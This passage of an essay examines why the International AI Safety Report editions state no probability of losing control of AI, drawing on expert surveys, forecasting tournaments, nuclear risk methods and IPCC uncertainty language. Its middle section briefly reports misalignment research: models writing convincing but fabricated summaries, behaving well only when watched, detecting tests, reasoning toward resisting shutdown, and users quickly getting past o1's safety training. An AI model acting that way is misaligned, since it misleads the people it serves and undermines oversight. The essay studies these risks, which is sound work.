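The objections had some effect. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), an interview given when the first full edition appeared, Seoighe said that Ireland had flagged the treatment of human rights in earlier drafts and that the UK team had dealt with it in later versions. Susan Leavy, one of the Irish experts he had consulted, became a senior adviser to the 2025 report. By then he also described focusing on what can go wrong as the report's job. He might have found the new tone more balanced or come to see the report's purpose differently.

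Seoighe said much of the remaining disagreement was about losing control of AI, which some people thought could happen fairly soon and others thought was decades away. "We just don't know to what extent or how quickly that might happen," he said. He was describing scientific uncertainty and did not mention any dispute between governments over wording.

The silence of the other 31 panel members is harder to interpret. They may have been satisfied with the text, or the Chair and secretariat may already have met their objections before the near-final version. Some may have disagreed but preferred not to say so publicly under their own names. The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 reports list no section on differing views, which could likewise mean that nobody dissented, that dissenters chose not to go on record, or that the option no longer existed in 2026.

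### "Technical feedback only"

The panel's role became narrower in 2026, at least as the report describes it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the panel "provided technical feedback only", and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. The 2024 rules had let members give feedback on "content", called for an effort to reach consensus, and given members the right to have dissent recorded. The 2026 description of the process mentions neither consensus within the panel nor a way to record dissent.

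The panel was also only one of many reviewers. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bengio had excluded all private companies from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest.

If the need for government agreement had kept probabilities out, a weaker role for the panel should have made it easier to include them, or at least to describe expert opinion more precisely. But the 2026 edition gives less information than the first two about how likely experts consider loss of control. This is evidence against the consensus explanation, but it isn't decisive, because the panel's role may not have changed much. "Technical feedback only" may describe a real change in how the panel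 worked, or it may just be a disclaimer that let nominees stay on the list without appearing to commit their governments to anything.

The phrase is also less restrictive than it looks. Whether a survey of experts is good enough to cite and whether an estimate rests on a defensible method are both technical questions. A nominee who disliked a probability for political reasons could properly have objected on either ground, and a writer who received the comment might not have known the motive.

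### How governments could use an official number

According to the politicisation argument, the writers left out a single probability because people would use it to attack their opponents in fights over regulation, given how much official support the report has. The argument is plausible, but the fact that a number could be misused doesn't show that this worry guided anyone.

The ten imaginary experts' estimates could be misused without anybody lying. Their average is 13.7 percent, but their median, the middle value when the estimates are in order, is 1 percent. A government that wanted to license AI developers could announce that experts put the chance of losing control at about 14 percent, while one that opposed licensing could announce that the typical expert puts it at 1 percent. If the International AI Safety Report had printed only one of these figures, it would have given one side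 an advantage without recommending any policy.

Governments that oppose regulation could also point out that any probability of catastrophe is a matter of judgement, and use this to discredit the whole report, including the parts on cyberattacks and fraud that rest on recorded incidents. Supporters of regulation could repeat the figure without its date or definition. An estimate for loss of control by 2100, including cases from which people recover, could soon be quoted as "a one in seven chance of extinction".

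A number would also be easy to bargain over. A nominee could propose changing one digit, from 5 percent to 3, and if the estimate is largely a matter of judgement, the writers might have no decisive reason to refuse. Softening a paragraph is harder because the nominee has to propose new sentences, and the writers can ask what evidence supports them.

However, governments can also quote words selectively. One that favours regulation can quote the 2026 phrase "sufficiently likely", and one that opposes it can quote "implausible" from the same passage. Even when the report gives no number, campaigners and ministers can choose figures from individual researchers, and there is no official text to compare them with. A full table of estimates might work better than a single figure or none, since anyone could check whether a politician had quoted only the estimates that suited them.

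Governments cared about who controlled texts of this kind. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), reporting on a meeting of specialists in AI and international relations, described AI's impacts as harder to measure and predict than those of climate change and "more deeply entangled in geopolitical tensions". When governments set up the UN's panel on AI, they wanted UN staff to provide administrative support and leave the reports' content to the experts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution.

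There is much less evidence that such concerns influenced Bengio's report on this point. Bengio does not seem to have given fear of misuse as a reason for leaving out a probability in any known interview or talk. The same is true of Clare and Carina Prunkl, the lead writers in 2026; Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the first two publications; and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of those two. The claim that they left it out to avoid politicisation is therefore an inference about their motives.

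These people have mostly described their aims in terms of evidence and balance. In his closing note to the interim report, Bengio wrote that it had been especially important to him to discuss capabilities and risks "in a balanced way". He wanted the next edition to be more explicit about how convincing individual studies were, and to give more nuanced and concise assessments. He was promising to judge evidence more openly, but he made no such promise about likelihood. "Balanced" could include a political concern, though any editor of a scientific review might also use the word.

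On the podcast, Clare explained the treatment of loss of control by saying that researchers had no clear model of which capabilities, at what level, would make it possible. He also said it was tempting to "throw up your hands" about the future pace of AI, but that this was not very useful for readers, so the team had brought in outside scenarios and forecasts. Their inclusion may suggest that political misuse of numbers was not the team's main worry, although a forecast of AI capabilities is less politically sensitive than a forecast of catastrophe, and other organisations were responsible for these.

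Casper said he and Clare searched the 2026 text for words such as "uncertain", "unclear", "debate" and "lacking", and found 283 of them in roughly 150 pages, or nearly two per page. He took this as a reason for humility and for something like the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty is not a reason to delay protective measures. Hedging was normal throughout the report, so the vague language on catastrophe does not need a special political explanation.

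Bengio, the report's Chair, is also an advocate outside it. In September 2026 he told members of the UN Security Council that they faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies offered "no convincing technical solutions" to catastrophic risks they themselves admitted. Anyone who disliked a high official probability could easily have dismissed it as the Chair's personal opinion, and a low one would have been awkward to reconcile with his speeches. The interim and 2025 reports carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the views of the Chair, of any individual contributor or of any supporting government. A subjective probability has to be somebody's view, and under this disclaimer it could not be attributed to nearly any of the people involved. This would be a good reason for Bengio to keep his own figure out of the text, but he has not said it was his reason.

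Governments don't all prefer vagueness, and at least one wanted more measurement. In a foreword to the 2026 report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, lists "limited quantitative benchmarks" among the weaknesses of risk management worldwide, though he does not ask for a probability of catastrophe.

### The withdrawal of the United States

The clearest sign of politics around the report is that the United States is absent from the 2026 edition. Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce was on the panel for both the interim report and the 2025 report. The membership list of July 2025 still had an American nominee, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department, but by February 2026 there was none. Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions and declined to sign the final one.

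It is unclear what there was to sign, because the 2024 rules contain no step at which panel members approve or endorse the text, and the 2026 report limits them to technical feedback. The report's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), more loosely describes the report as "backed by" a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. A government that leaves its nominee on the list therefore appears to support the report, even though the rules don't ask for its endorsement. Without a veto, a government can protest strongly only by removing its nominee.

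The reason for the withdrawal is not documented, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment when the report came out. American officials may have objected to something in the text, perhaps including its treatment of catastrophic risk, or they might have withdrawn whatever the text contained. The United States had also withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and at a Security Council debate in 2025 it opposed "any and all multilateral AI governance initiatives", in the words of CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. This pattern makes a general retreat the more likely explanation, though officials may also have objected to the content.

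The withdrawal had little practical effect on the report, which needed no government's approval. It may still have mattered to Bengio, the Chair, who said at the time that the wider the agreement around the world, the better. That view would probably have made him reluctant to give a doubtful government another reason to leave, and a probability of catastrophe would have been an obvious one. We don't know whether he considered this, and there is no published account of American officials asking for a change to any sentence about likelihood.

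The timing also counts against American pressure as an explanation for the missing number. Neither the interim report nor the 2025 report gave a probability of catastrophe, and their writers finished both under President Joe Biden, whose government had joined the Bletchley Park agreement. The 2026 report had no American backing and still gave no probability. It is weaker evidence, though, because the United States was commenting on drafts for part of the year in which Bengio and his colleagues wrote it.

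## Why the authors held that the evidence could not yield a number

The editions of the International AI Safety Report attribute the uncertainty about loss of control to the state of the science. In the interim report, Bengio and the writing group wrote that researchers had no agreed method for assessing how likely it is and had done little work on the question. These gaps are a good reason to distrust any single figure, but a weaker reason to leave out estimates that others had already published.

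### Opinion as a stand-in for research

The interim report's chapter on loss of control says that expert opinion "can provide alternative guidance" while research is scarce, but it ends by saying that scientists' opinions "cannot replace this research". So Bengio and the writing group saw some value in expert opinion, and they summarised it in words. They seem to have objected to treating it as a measurement.

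Asking a hundred doctors how likely an untested drug is to work raises the same problem. Their average answer shows what doctors believe, and asking a thousand more would show it more precisely, but only a trial can show whether the drug works. Still, a hospital that had to decide before the trial would want to know whether the doctors' answers clustered around 5 percent or 50 percent.

In the 2025 report, Bengio and the other writers extended the complaint to AI risks in general. They found no fully validated, systematic way to assess how severe or likely the harms from general-purpose AI are. Developers mostly assess risk by testing finished models, but a test result is hard to turn into a probability of harm. For example, testers might find that a model gives dangerous instructions in one of every thousand attempts. To get a yearly probability of harm, they would also need to know how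 many people will try, how many of those could carry out the instructions, and how many would have managed without the model.

A clean test result is just as hard to convert into a probability. Developers often hire a "red team" to attack a system and find its flaws, but a flaw isn't necessarily unlikely just because the red team missed it. Users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 within days of its release.

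### Two questions with mixed evidence

The 2025 report asks whether AI systems will gain the capabilities needed for active loss of control and whether any would use them. Dividing a hard question like this often makes it easier to estimate, but the evidence on both parts is mixed.

For capabilities, researchers don't know exactly what to measure. Bengio and the other writers list ten candidates, including deception, persuasion and offensive hacking, but there is no consensus on which combination would be enough. The answer also depends on safeguards, because an AI system needs more capability to evade better monitoring, and some kinds of AI progress could improve that monitoring. Many of the ten capabilities had no widely accepted test in January 2025, and researchers disagreed about how to interpret existing results.

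The evidence on whether systems would use such capabilities is also mixed. Much of it concerns misalignment, a system's tendency to act against the intentions of the people who build or use it. One cause is faulty feedback during training. In one study, people with limited time rated an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, often with invented quotations. The problem could get worse as AI systems take on tasks that people find harder to check. It could also get easier to manage, because AI systems can already help people give faster or more accurate feedback, and training on human feedback has made models much less likely to produce offensive text.

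A system can also learn the wrong lesson from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location. More varied training usually reduces such mistakes. But a system that can tell when people are watching might learn to behave well only then. According to Bengio and his co-authors, the available experiments reveal little about how likely this is in practice.

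Some researchers have tried to settle the matter with mathematics. In their models, most of the goals that a sufficiently capable system might acquire would give it a reason to resist being switched off, since it could not pursue the goal afterwards. This would make loss of control probable only if training were equally likely to produce any of the possible goals. Some of the key models assume this for simplicity, but it is false, because developers have a lot of influence over which goals a system learns.

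To combine the two questions, one would multiply:

P(loss of control) = P(capabilities) × P(successful use against control | capabilities)

Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence is compatible with anything from 5 to 80 percent for the first term and from 1 to 50 percent for the second. The product then lies between 0.05 and 40 percent, an 800-fold range. The third factor in the 2026 report, the environment in which people deploy a system, would probably widen the range further. Dividing the question this way helps researchers see what to study, but it doesn't narrow the answer much.

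Bengio and the other writers call the probability of loss of control "particularly contested" compared with that of other AI risks. They think people disagree partly because the evidence is hard to interpret and extrapolate from. A year later, Bengio and colleagues listed the lack of "detailed threat modelling and uncertainty estimation" among the main evidence gaps. They also judged that the evidence had grown but was still not enough to determine reliably whether today's capabilities and tendencies would develop into a risk of loss of control.

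### How engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident

The 2025 report states in its executive summary that methods for managing AI risks often come with "no quantitative risk estimation or guarantees" of the kind available in other safety-critical fields. One of its examples is nuclear power, where some regulators require operators to estimate the probability of certain accidents and keep it below a set limit.

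Engineers build such an estimate from the failure rates of a plant's parts. They start with an event that could lead to an accident, list the safety systems that would have to fail afterwards, and multiply the probabilities. Here is a simplified case with invented numbers. A plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the operators don't restore power in time to save the reactor core in one case out of ten. The yearly probability of core damage by this route is then

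0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002

or two in a million. The engineers do the same for every other route they can think of and add up the results. The failure rates can come from the records of many similar generators, pumps and valves, so the engineers can estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened.

The method can give a wrong answer, because the calculation above assumes that the two generators fail independently. If a flood would disable both in one of every hundred power losses, the answer rises to about 52 in a million, 26 times as high. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply and the tsunami that followed disabled most of the backup generators. But an engineer who knows about the flood risk can add it to the calculation and see how much difference it makes.

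AI developers can't do this yet because they have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model automatically, and developers can't explain what most of its internal components do. Bengio and the other writers say that AI models are currently understood more like growing brains or biological cells than like aeroplanes or power plants. Unlike a generator, some AI models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

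Some researchers have started to adapt the nuclear method, probabilistic risk assessment, to AI anyway. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues list it among the methods for analysing AI risks, along with forecasting and the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers several rounds of questionnaires to move towards a consensus. Methods for estimating likelihood therefore existed by 2026, but nobody had shown that any of them gave reliable answers for loss of control.

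### The estimates that already existed

Others had been estimating the probability of AI catastrophe for years, mainly by asking experts and forecasters. The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports answers given in late 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15 percent of those invited took part.

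The organisers randomly assigned respondents different versions of the survey's question about catastrophe. The basic version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another added a limit of 100 years. A third specified humans' inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a more elaborate method, a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts on AI or other global risks and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting competitions. They first made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them. Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in 2023. Their paper, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, defined extinction as a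 world population below 5,000 and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 1,321 researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% | 16% |
| AI Impacts survey, 655 researchers | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| AI Impacts survey, 661 researchers | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% | 19% |
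| Tournament, AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | |
| Tournament, AI experts | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | |

These figures support the interim report's caution in at least one respect. The survey question that named a cause got a higher median than the question that allowed any cause. That is logically inconsistent, because every catastrophe from inability to control AI is also a catastrophe from AI. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. But with more than 600 people in each group, the wording most likely changed the answers. Describing a specific way for something to happen can make it seem more probable.

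Wording had an even larger effect on the survey's answers about timing. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When they asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2116. The two milestones differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a 69-year gap.

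Debate didn't bring the tournament's two groups to agreement either. After months of discussion, the AI experts' median for extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The institute then ran a smaller project in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spent eight weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, and the sceptical group's rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent.

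Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers think about AI in general. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academic researchers. ("P(doom)" is common slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and reported how familiar they were with certain ideas from AI safety research. He didn't ask them for probabilities.

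The answers tended to fall into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and were more likely to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. Others saw future AI as an agent that might be uncontrollable, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Respondents who knew less about AI safety research tended to be less worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

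Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. This may be true, but the correlation between knowing one central concept and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which would account for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Field also had respondents read one of four texts, three of which warned about technological risks, and found no statistically significant differences in how the texts affected their views.

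The survey also shows why a rating can't simply be converted into a probability. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20 percent agreed with both. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 2 percent and hears colleagues talk about 50 percent would have good reason to do so.

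### The case against using such probabilities in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case against basing policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. They published it in their newsletter as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Both contributed to the International AI Safety Report, Narayanan as a senior adviser to all three editions and Kapoor as a member of the writing group in 2025 and 2026.

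Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to get a probability. The first is to count similar past events, but there are none for human extinction caused by AI. The second is to derive it from a well-tested theory, but there is no such theory of how advanced AI will behave or how societies will respond. The third is personal judgement. They accept that some people are good at forecasting certain kinds of events, but see no evidence that this skill extends to a rare and unprecedented one.

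Such evidence would be hard to find. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent probability to each of 100 unrelated disasters, but the true probability of each is one in 10,000, so the forecaster is wrong by a factor of 100. Most likely, none of the disasters will happen, but there would be a 37 percent chance of that even if the forecaster were right. AI extinction is a single question, and even a hundred resolved questions would be only weak evidence of an error this large.

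Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that some of the published figures are too high, because people who believe in the risk are more likely to go into AI safety research and be asked for estimates. They worry that putting a number on a guess makes it look like the result of an analysis. In their view, a government that wants to restrict what people do should be able to justify this with evidence that citizens can examine. They still favour policies on AI risks that would be useful whether or not the worst fears are justified.

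Forecasters have answers to parts of this argument. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped run the 2022 tournament, had earlier led a team in a large forecasting competition funded by a US intelligence research agency. Most of its questions concerned one-off political and economic events, and the best participants gave probabilities that matched how often such events happened. But most of the questions were settled within about a year, and few concerned outcomes as improbable or as far from experience as human extinction.

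The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander gives a different defence in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), published a few months before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. He argues that a number is just a clearer way of saying what people otherwise say with words like "unlikely", and that giving one doesn't imply a particular amount of knowledge. This is a fair point against the editions' own vocabulary, because the 2025 report's "modest-likelihood" is also a judgement, based on the same evidence as a figure would be. If that evidence can't support "about 5 percent", it isn't obvious that it can support "modest". The best reply is probably that readers treat the two differently, and most will take a percentage in an official report to be more than an opinion.

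In a 2025 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute checked some of the tournament's shorter-term predictions. It found that the experts and the superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, so their records gave no good reason to prefer one group's estimate of extinction to the other's. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent probability of happening by then, while the experts had given it 8.6 percent. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasting skill in this field, but it doesn't support the view that the true risk must be lower than the forecasts, since the forecasters had expected too little of AI.

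Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against a government treating 5 percent, or 0.38 percent, as an established fact. Their case against printing the estimates in a scientific report is less conclusive, because a report could put the estimates next to the reasons for doubting them. Their essay also can't explain why the first edition gave no probability, because that edition came out two months before the essay. The essay may have had more influence later. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the tournament's report, joined the writing group for the 2026 edition, which also included Kapoor. A group that included both would have found it hard to agree on a joint estimate, though there is no public record that anyone proposed one.

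### Contributors with figures of their own

Several contributors have publicly given their own probabilities of catastrophe. Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC in 2023 that he put the probability that AI would turn out catastrophic at about 20 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a senior adviser to the 2025 and 2026 reports, told the BBC in December 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years.

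Hinton had explained earlier in 2024 that he personally put the existential risk above 50 percent, but lowered his estimate to 10 to 20 percent to account for people he knew who thought the risk much smaller. The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes experts' estimates harder to combine. If Hinton's figure already includes his colleagues' opinions, averaging it with theirs counts those opinions twice. A survey would have to specify whether respondents should give their own impressions or their views after considering everyone else's.

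Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was a senior adviser to the interim report until he took a post at the US AI Safety Institute. In 2023 he published several estimates, including a 22 percent probability that AI systems would take over and a 20 percent probability that most humans would die within ten years of the development of powerful AI. He put the probability that humanity would somehow have irreversibly damaged its future by then at 46 percent. A journalist could honestly report his "probability of doom" as either 20 or 46 percent.

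Field cites estimates at both extremes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a founder of modern machine learning, thinks it is effectively zero. The range of published opinion therefore rules out almost no probability. It would be more useful to know how many researchers are near each end, but this is hard to find out.

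### One pooled figure or the whole spread

An invented example shows why. Suppose every expert belongs to one of three groups, which put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent, 5 percent and 50 percent. The first panel has 40 percent of its members in the lowest group, 40 percent in the middle and 20 percent in the highest. In the second panel the shares are 60, 35 and 5 percent. The mean for the first panel is

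0.4 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 12.04%

The table also includes a third method that some forecasters prefer. It converts each probability into odds (5 percent is odds of 1 to 19), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability.

| Panel (shares at 0.1%, 5% and 50%) | Mean | Median | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 12.0% | 5% | 1.9% |
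| 60%, 35%, 5% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The two panels share the same evidence about AI and the same three opinions, and differ only in how many experts hold each opinion. Yet the mean falls by almost two thirds from the first panel to the second, and the median falls by a factor of 50. The median changes so much because it jumps from one group's answer to another's as soon as the group with the lowest estimate becomes a majority. The mean depends heavily on the most worried experts, who make up a fifth of the first panel but contribute 10 of the 12 percentage points in its mean.

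It is hard to tell which panel a real survey resembles. A survey of a population like the second panel would produce the first if the most worried experts were six times as likely to respond as the least worried. Response rates alone seem unlikely to differ that much, but the choice of whom to invite can have a similar effect. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a single fellowship programme. On average, the safety researchers rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.57 for people working in industry. A few dozen more invitations to either group would have changed the overall average.

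This is a serious argument against publishing one pooled figure. Nobody in the first panel believes the chance is 12 percent, but a reader who saw only that number might think the experts roughly agreed on it. The mean is still useful to a minister who wants to weigh expected losses and has no reason to trust one expert over another. That minister should use it, because a one-in-five chance that the pessimists are right is a large part of the risk.

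Publishing the full spread avoids implying agreement. It also makes the sampling problem visible, though it doesn't solve it, because the shares still depend on who was invited and who answered. A reader who doubts that as many as 20 percent of experts are in the highest group can change that share to 5 percent and redo the sum.

Bengio and the other writers had good reason not to combine the views of the three groups of experts in the interim and 2025 reports into one number of their own. That reason doesn't justify leaving out what each group meant by "likely" or "implausible". A writer could have learned this by asking a few members of each group, even without an agreed method for assessing the risk itself.

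## How the climate panel states likelihood, and where it declined to

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which partly inspired the drafting rules of the International AI Safety Report, gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. For example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent. The IPCC also has rules for when not to use these terms, and on a strict reading those rules would cover loss of control of AI. The IPCC's example therefore helps to defend the AI report's decision to give no probability, but it doesn't excuse leaving "modest-likelihood" undefined.

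### Confidence and likelihood

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two scales. One measures confidence, meaning how well the science supports a finding. A team of authors rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It then combines the two ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. There is no formula for this step. The other scale measures likelihood, the probability that something happens or is true:

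| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome that is very likely is also likely. Authors can base a likelihood on statistics, on models or on structured questioning of experts. If they know enough to give a narrower range, such as 90 to 95 percent, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they state the range instead of the word.

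A probability can be stated with high or low confidence. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can be very confident that the chance of heads is 50 percent, while someone who knows nothing about the coin might give the same answer with very little confidence. The IPCC's rules are meant to distinguish these cases. IPCC authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, and they should assign a likelihood to an event only if their confidence is high or very high.

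When agreement is high and evidence is robust, authors give a confidence level or a likelihood. When only one of those conditions is met, they still do so where possible. When agreement is low and evidence is limited, they give neither, and report "limited evidence, low agreement" with an explanation.

Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* examined how three later IPCC reports used the scheme. The IPCC had not updated it since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear.

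The IPCC's scale is also coarse at the low end, where most estimates of AI catastrophe lie. The AI experts' 3 percent and the surveyed researchers' 5 percent would both be "very unlikely", and even the 20 percent that Bengio gave in 2023 would be "unlikely". A minister who heard that Bengio considered an AI catastrophe unlikely would probably misunderstand his position, even though the word would match the IPCC's definition.

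### What readers make of the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the terms as the IPCC defines them. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, four of them slightly altered. That report followed earlier guidance with nearly the same terms. The volunteers estimated the probability that the authors meant in each sentence. Some saw the sentences alone, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

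| Term | IPCC definition | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

The median volunteer gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability when the sentence didn't include a numerical range. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. Access to the definitions helped only a little. Printing the range in the sentence helped more, but 41 percent of the estimates still fell outside the IPCC's definition, down from 53 percent.

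These volunteers came from one American university, but a much larger study found the same tendency elsewhere. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Among Australian and British readers, only 26 percent of interpretations matched the IPCC's definitions. Definitions based on how people ordinarily use the words would have raised that to about 40 percent. Budescu recommended changing the definitions and printing a numerical range every time a term appears.

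The pull towards 50 percent matters a great deal for catastrophes. If a writer uses "very unlikely" to mean 3 percent and the reader takes it to mean 33 percent, the reader overestimates the risk elevenfold. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that people may read the same word differently depending on how serious the outcome is. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants, in which people saw less scientific consensus behind an outcome described as "unlikely" than behind one with "a small probability".

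Readers can misread the AI report's phrases in all of these ways, and they have no table of definitions to consult. The experiments are a good argument for printing a number, but only if the writers have one in mind.

### Governments and the summary for policymakers

After scientists finish the chapters of an IPCC report, delegates of the member governments meet to approve its summary for policymakers, line by line and by consensus. A single delegation can therefore hold up a sentence in the summary, whereas Bengio, as Chair of the AI report, could overrule an objector. The scientists attend the meeting and can resist changes that would contradict the chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing.

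Governments are slow to reach consensus even when no scientific finding is at stake. In February 2025 they failed to agree in Hangzhou on a timeline for the IPCC's next set of reports, although the session ended more than 30 hours late, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). They failed again in Lima that autumn, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025).

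Any government can block a sentence in an IPCC summary, yet governments have approved summaries full of probabilities. In the 2007 summary, the IPCC stated that most of the warming since the mid-20th century was "very likely" due to the human-caused increase in greenhouse gases, meaning a probability above 90 percent. It also gave a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The governments that accepted these figures included large producers of oil and coal, so the approval procedure doesn't necessarily keep probabilities out. Climate scientists had much stronger evidence to show doubters than AI researchers have, which suggests that the strength of the evidence matters more than the procedure.

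### Emission scenarios without probabilities

The IPCC has also declined to give probabilities. In 2000 it published scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions, based on different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology, but it did not estimate how likely any of them was.

Stephen Schneider, a Stanford climatologist who had co-written the IPCC's first guidance on uncertainty, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers could not judge a danger without some idea of its probability. If the experts gave none, he argued, people who knew less would supply their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurement, and that this doesn't apply to future emissions, which depend on what societies choose to do.

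Schneider was at least partly right about the users. Ho, Budescu and colleagues write in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (2019) that people who work with scenarios often look for probabilities and, when they find none, sometimes pick a few scenarios or treat them all as equally likely. Ho and colleagues therefore asked experts for their own judgements. Schneider also pursued a probabilistic approach himself, with Mastrandrea, in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (2005).

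But Grübler and Nakicenovic had a point about what such a probability would mean, because a government that reads "high emissions are 70 percent likely" may itself help determine whether emissions are high.

In 2007 the IPCC gave probabilities for how much the planet would warm under each emissions scenario, but not for the scenarios themselves. Its summary put the likely warming by the 2090s, relative to 1980–1999, at 1.1°C to 2.9°C in the lowest of six main scenarios and 2.4°C to 6.4°C in the highest. A planner could see that warming of more than 4°C was roughly as likely as not in the highest scenario and improbable in the lowest, but still had to decide which scenario to prepare for.

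The International AI Safety Report could have copied this arrangement, giving a probability of loss of control for each speed of AI progress without saying which speed was likely. Its conditional judgement of 2025 was a step towards this. But in the climate case, only the human part of the problem was in dispute. Scientists had physical models that connected emissions to warming, and could compare those models with observations. Nobody has a similar model connecting AI capabilities to loss of control, so a table with a row for each speed of progress would still have lacked the probabilities.

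### The ice left out of the table

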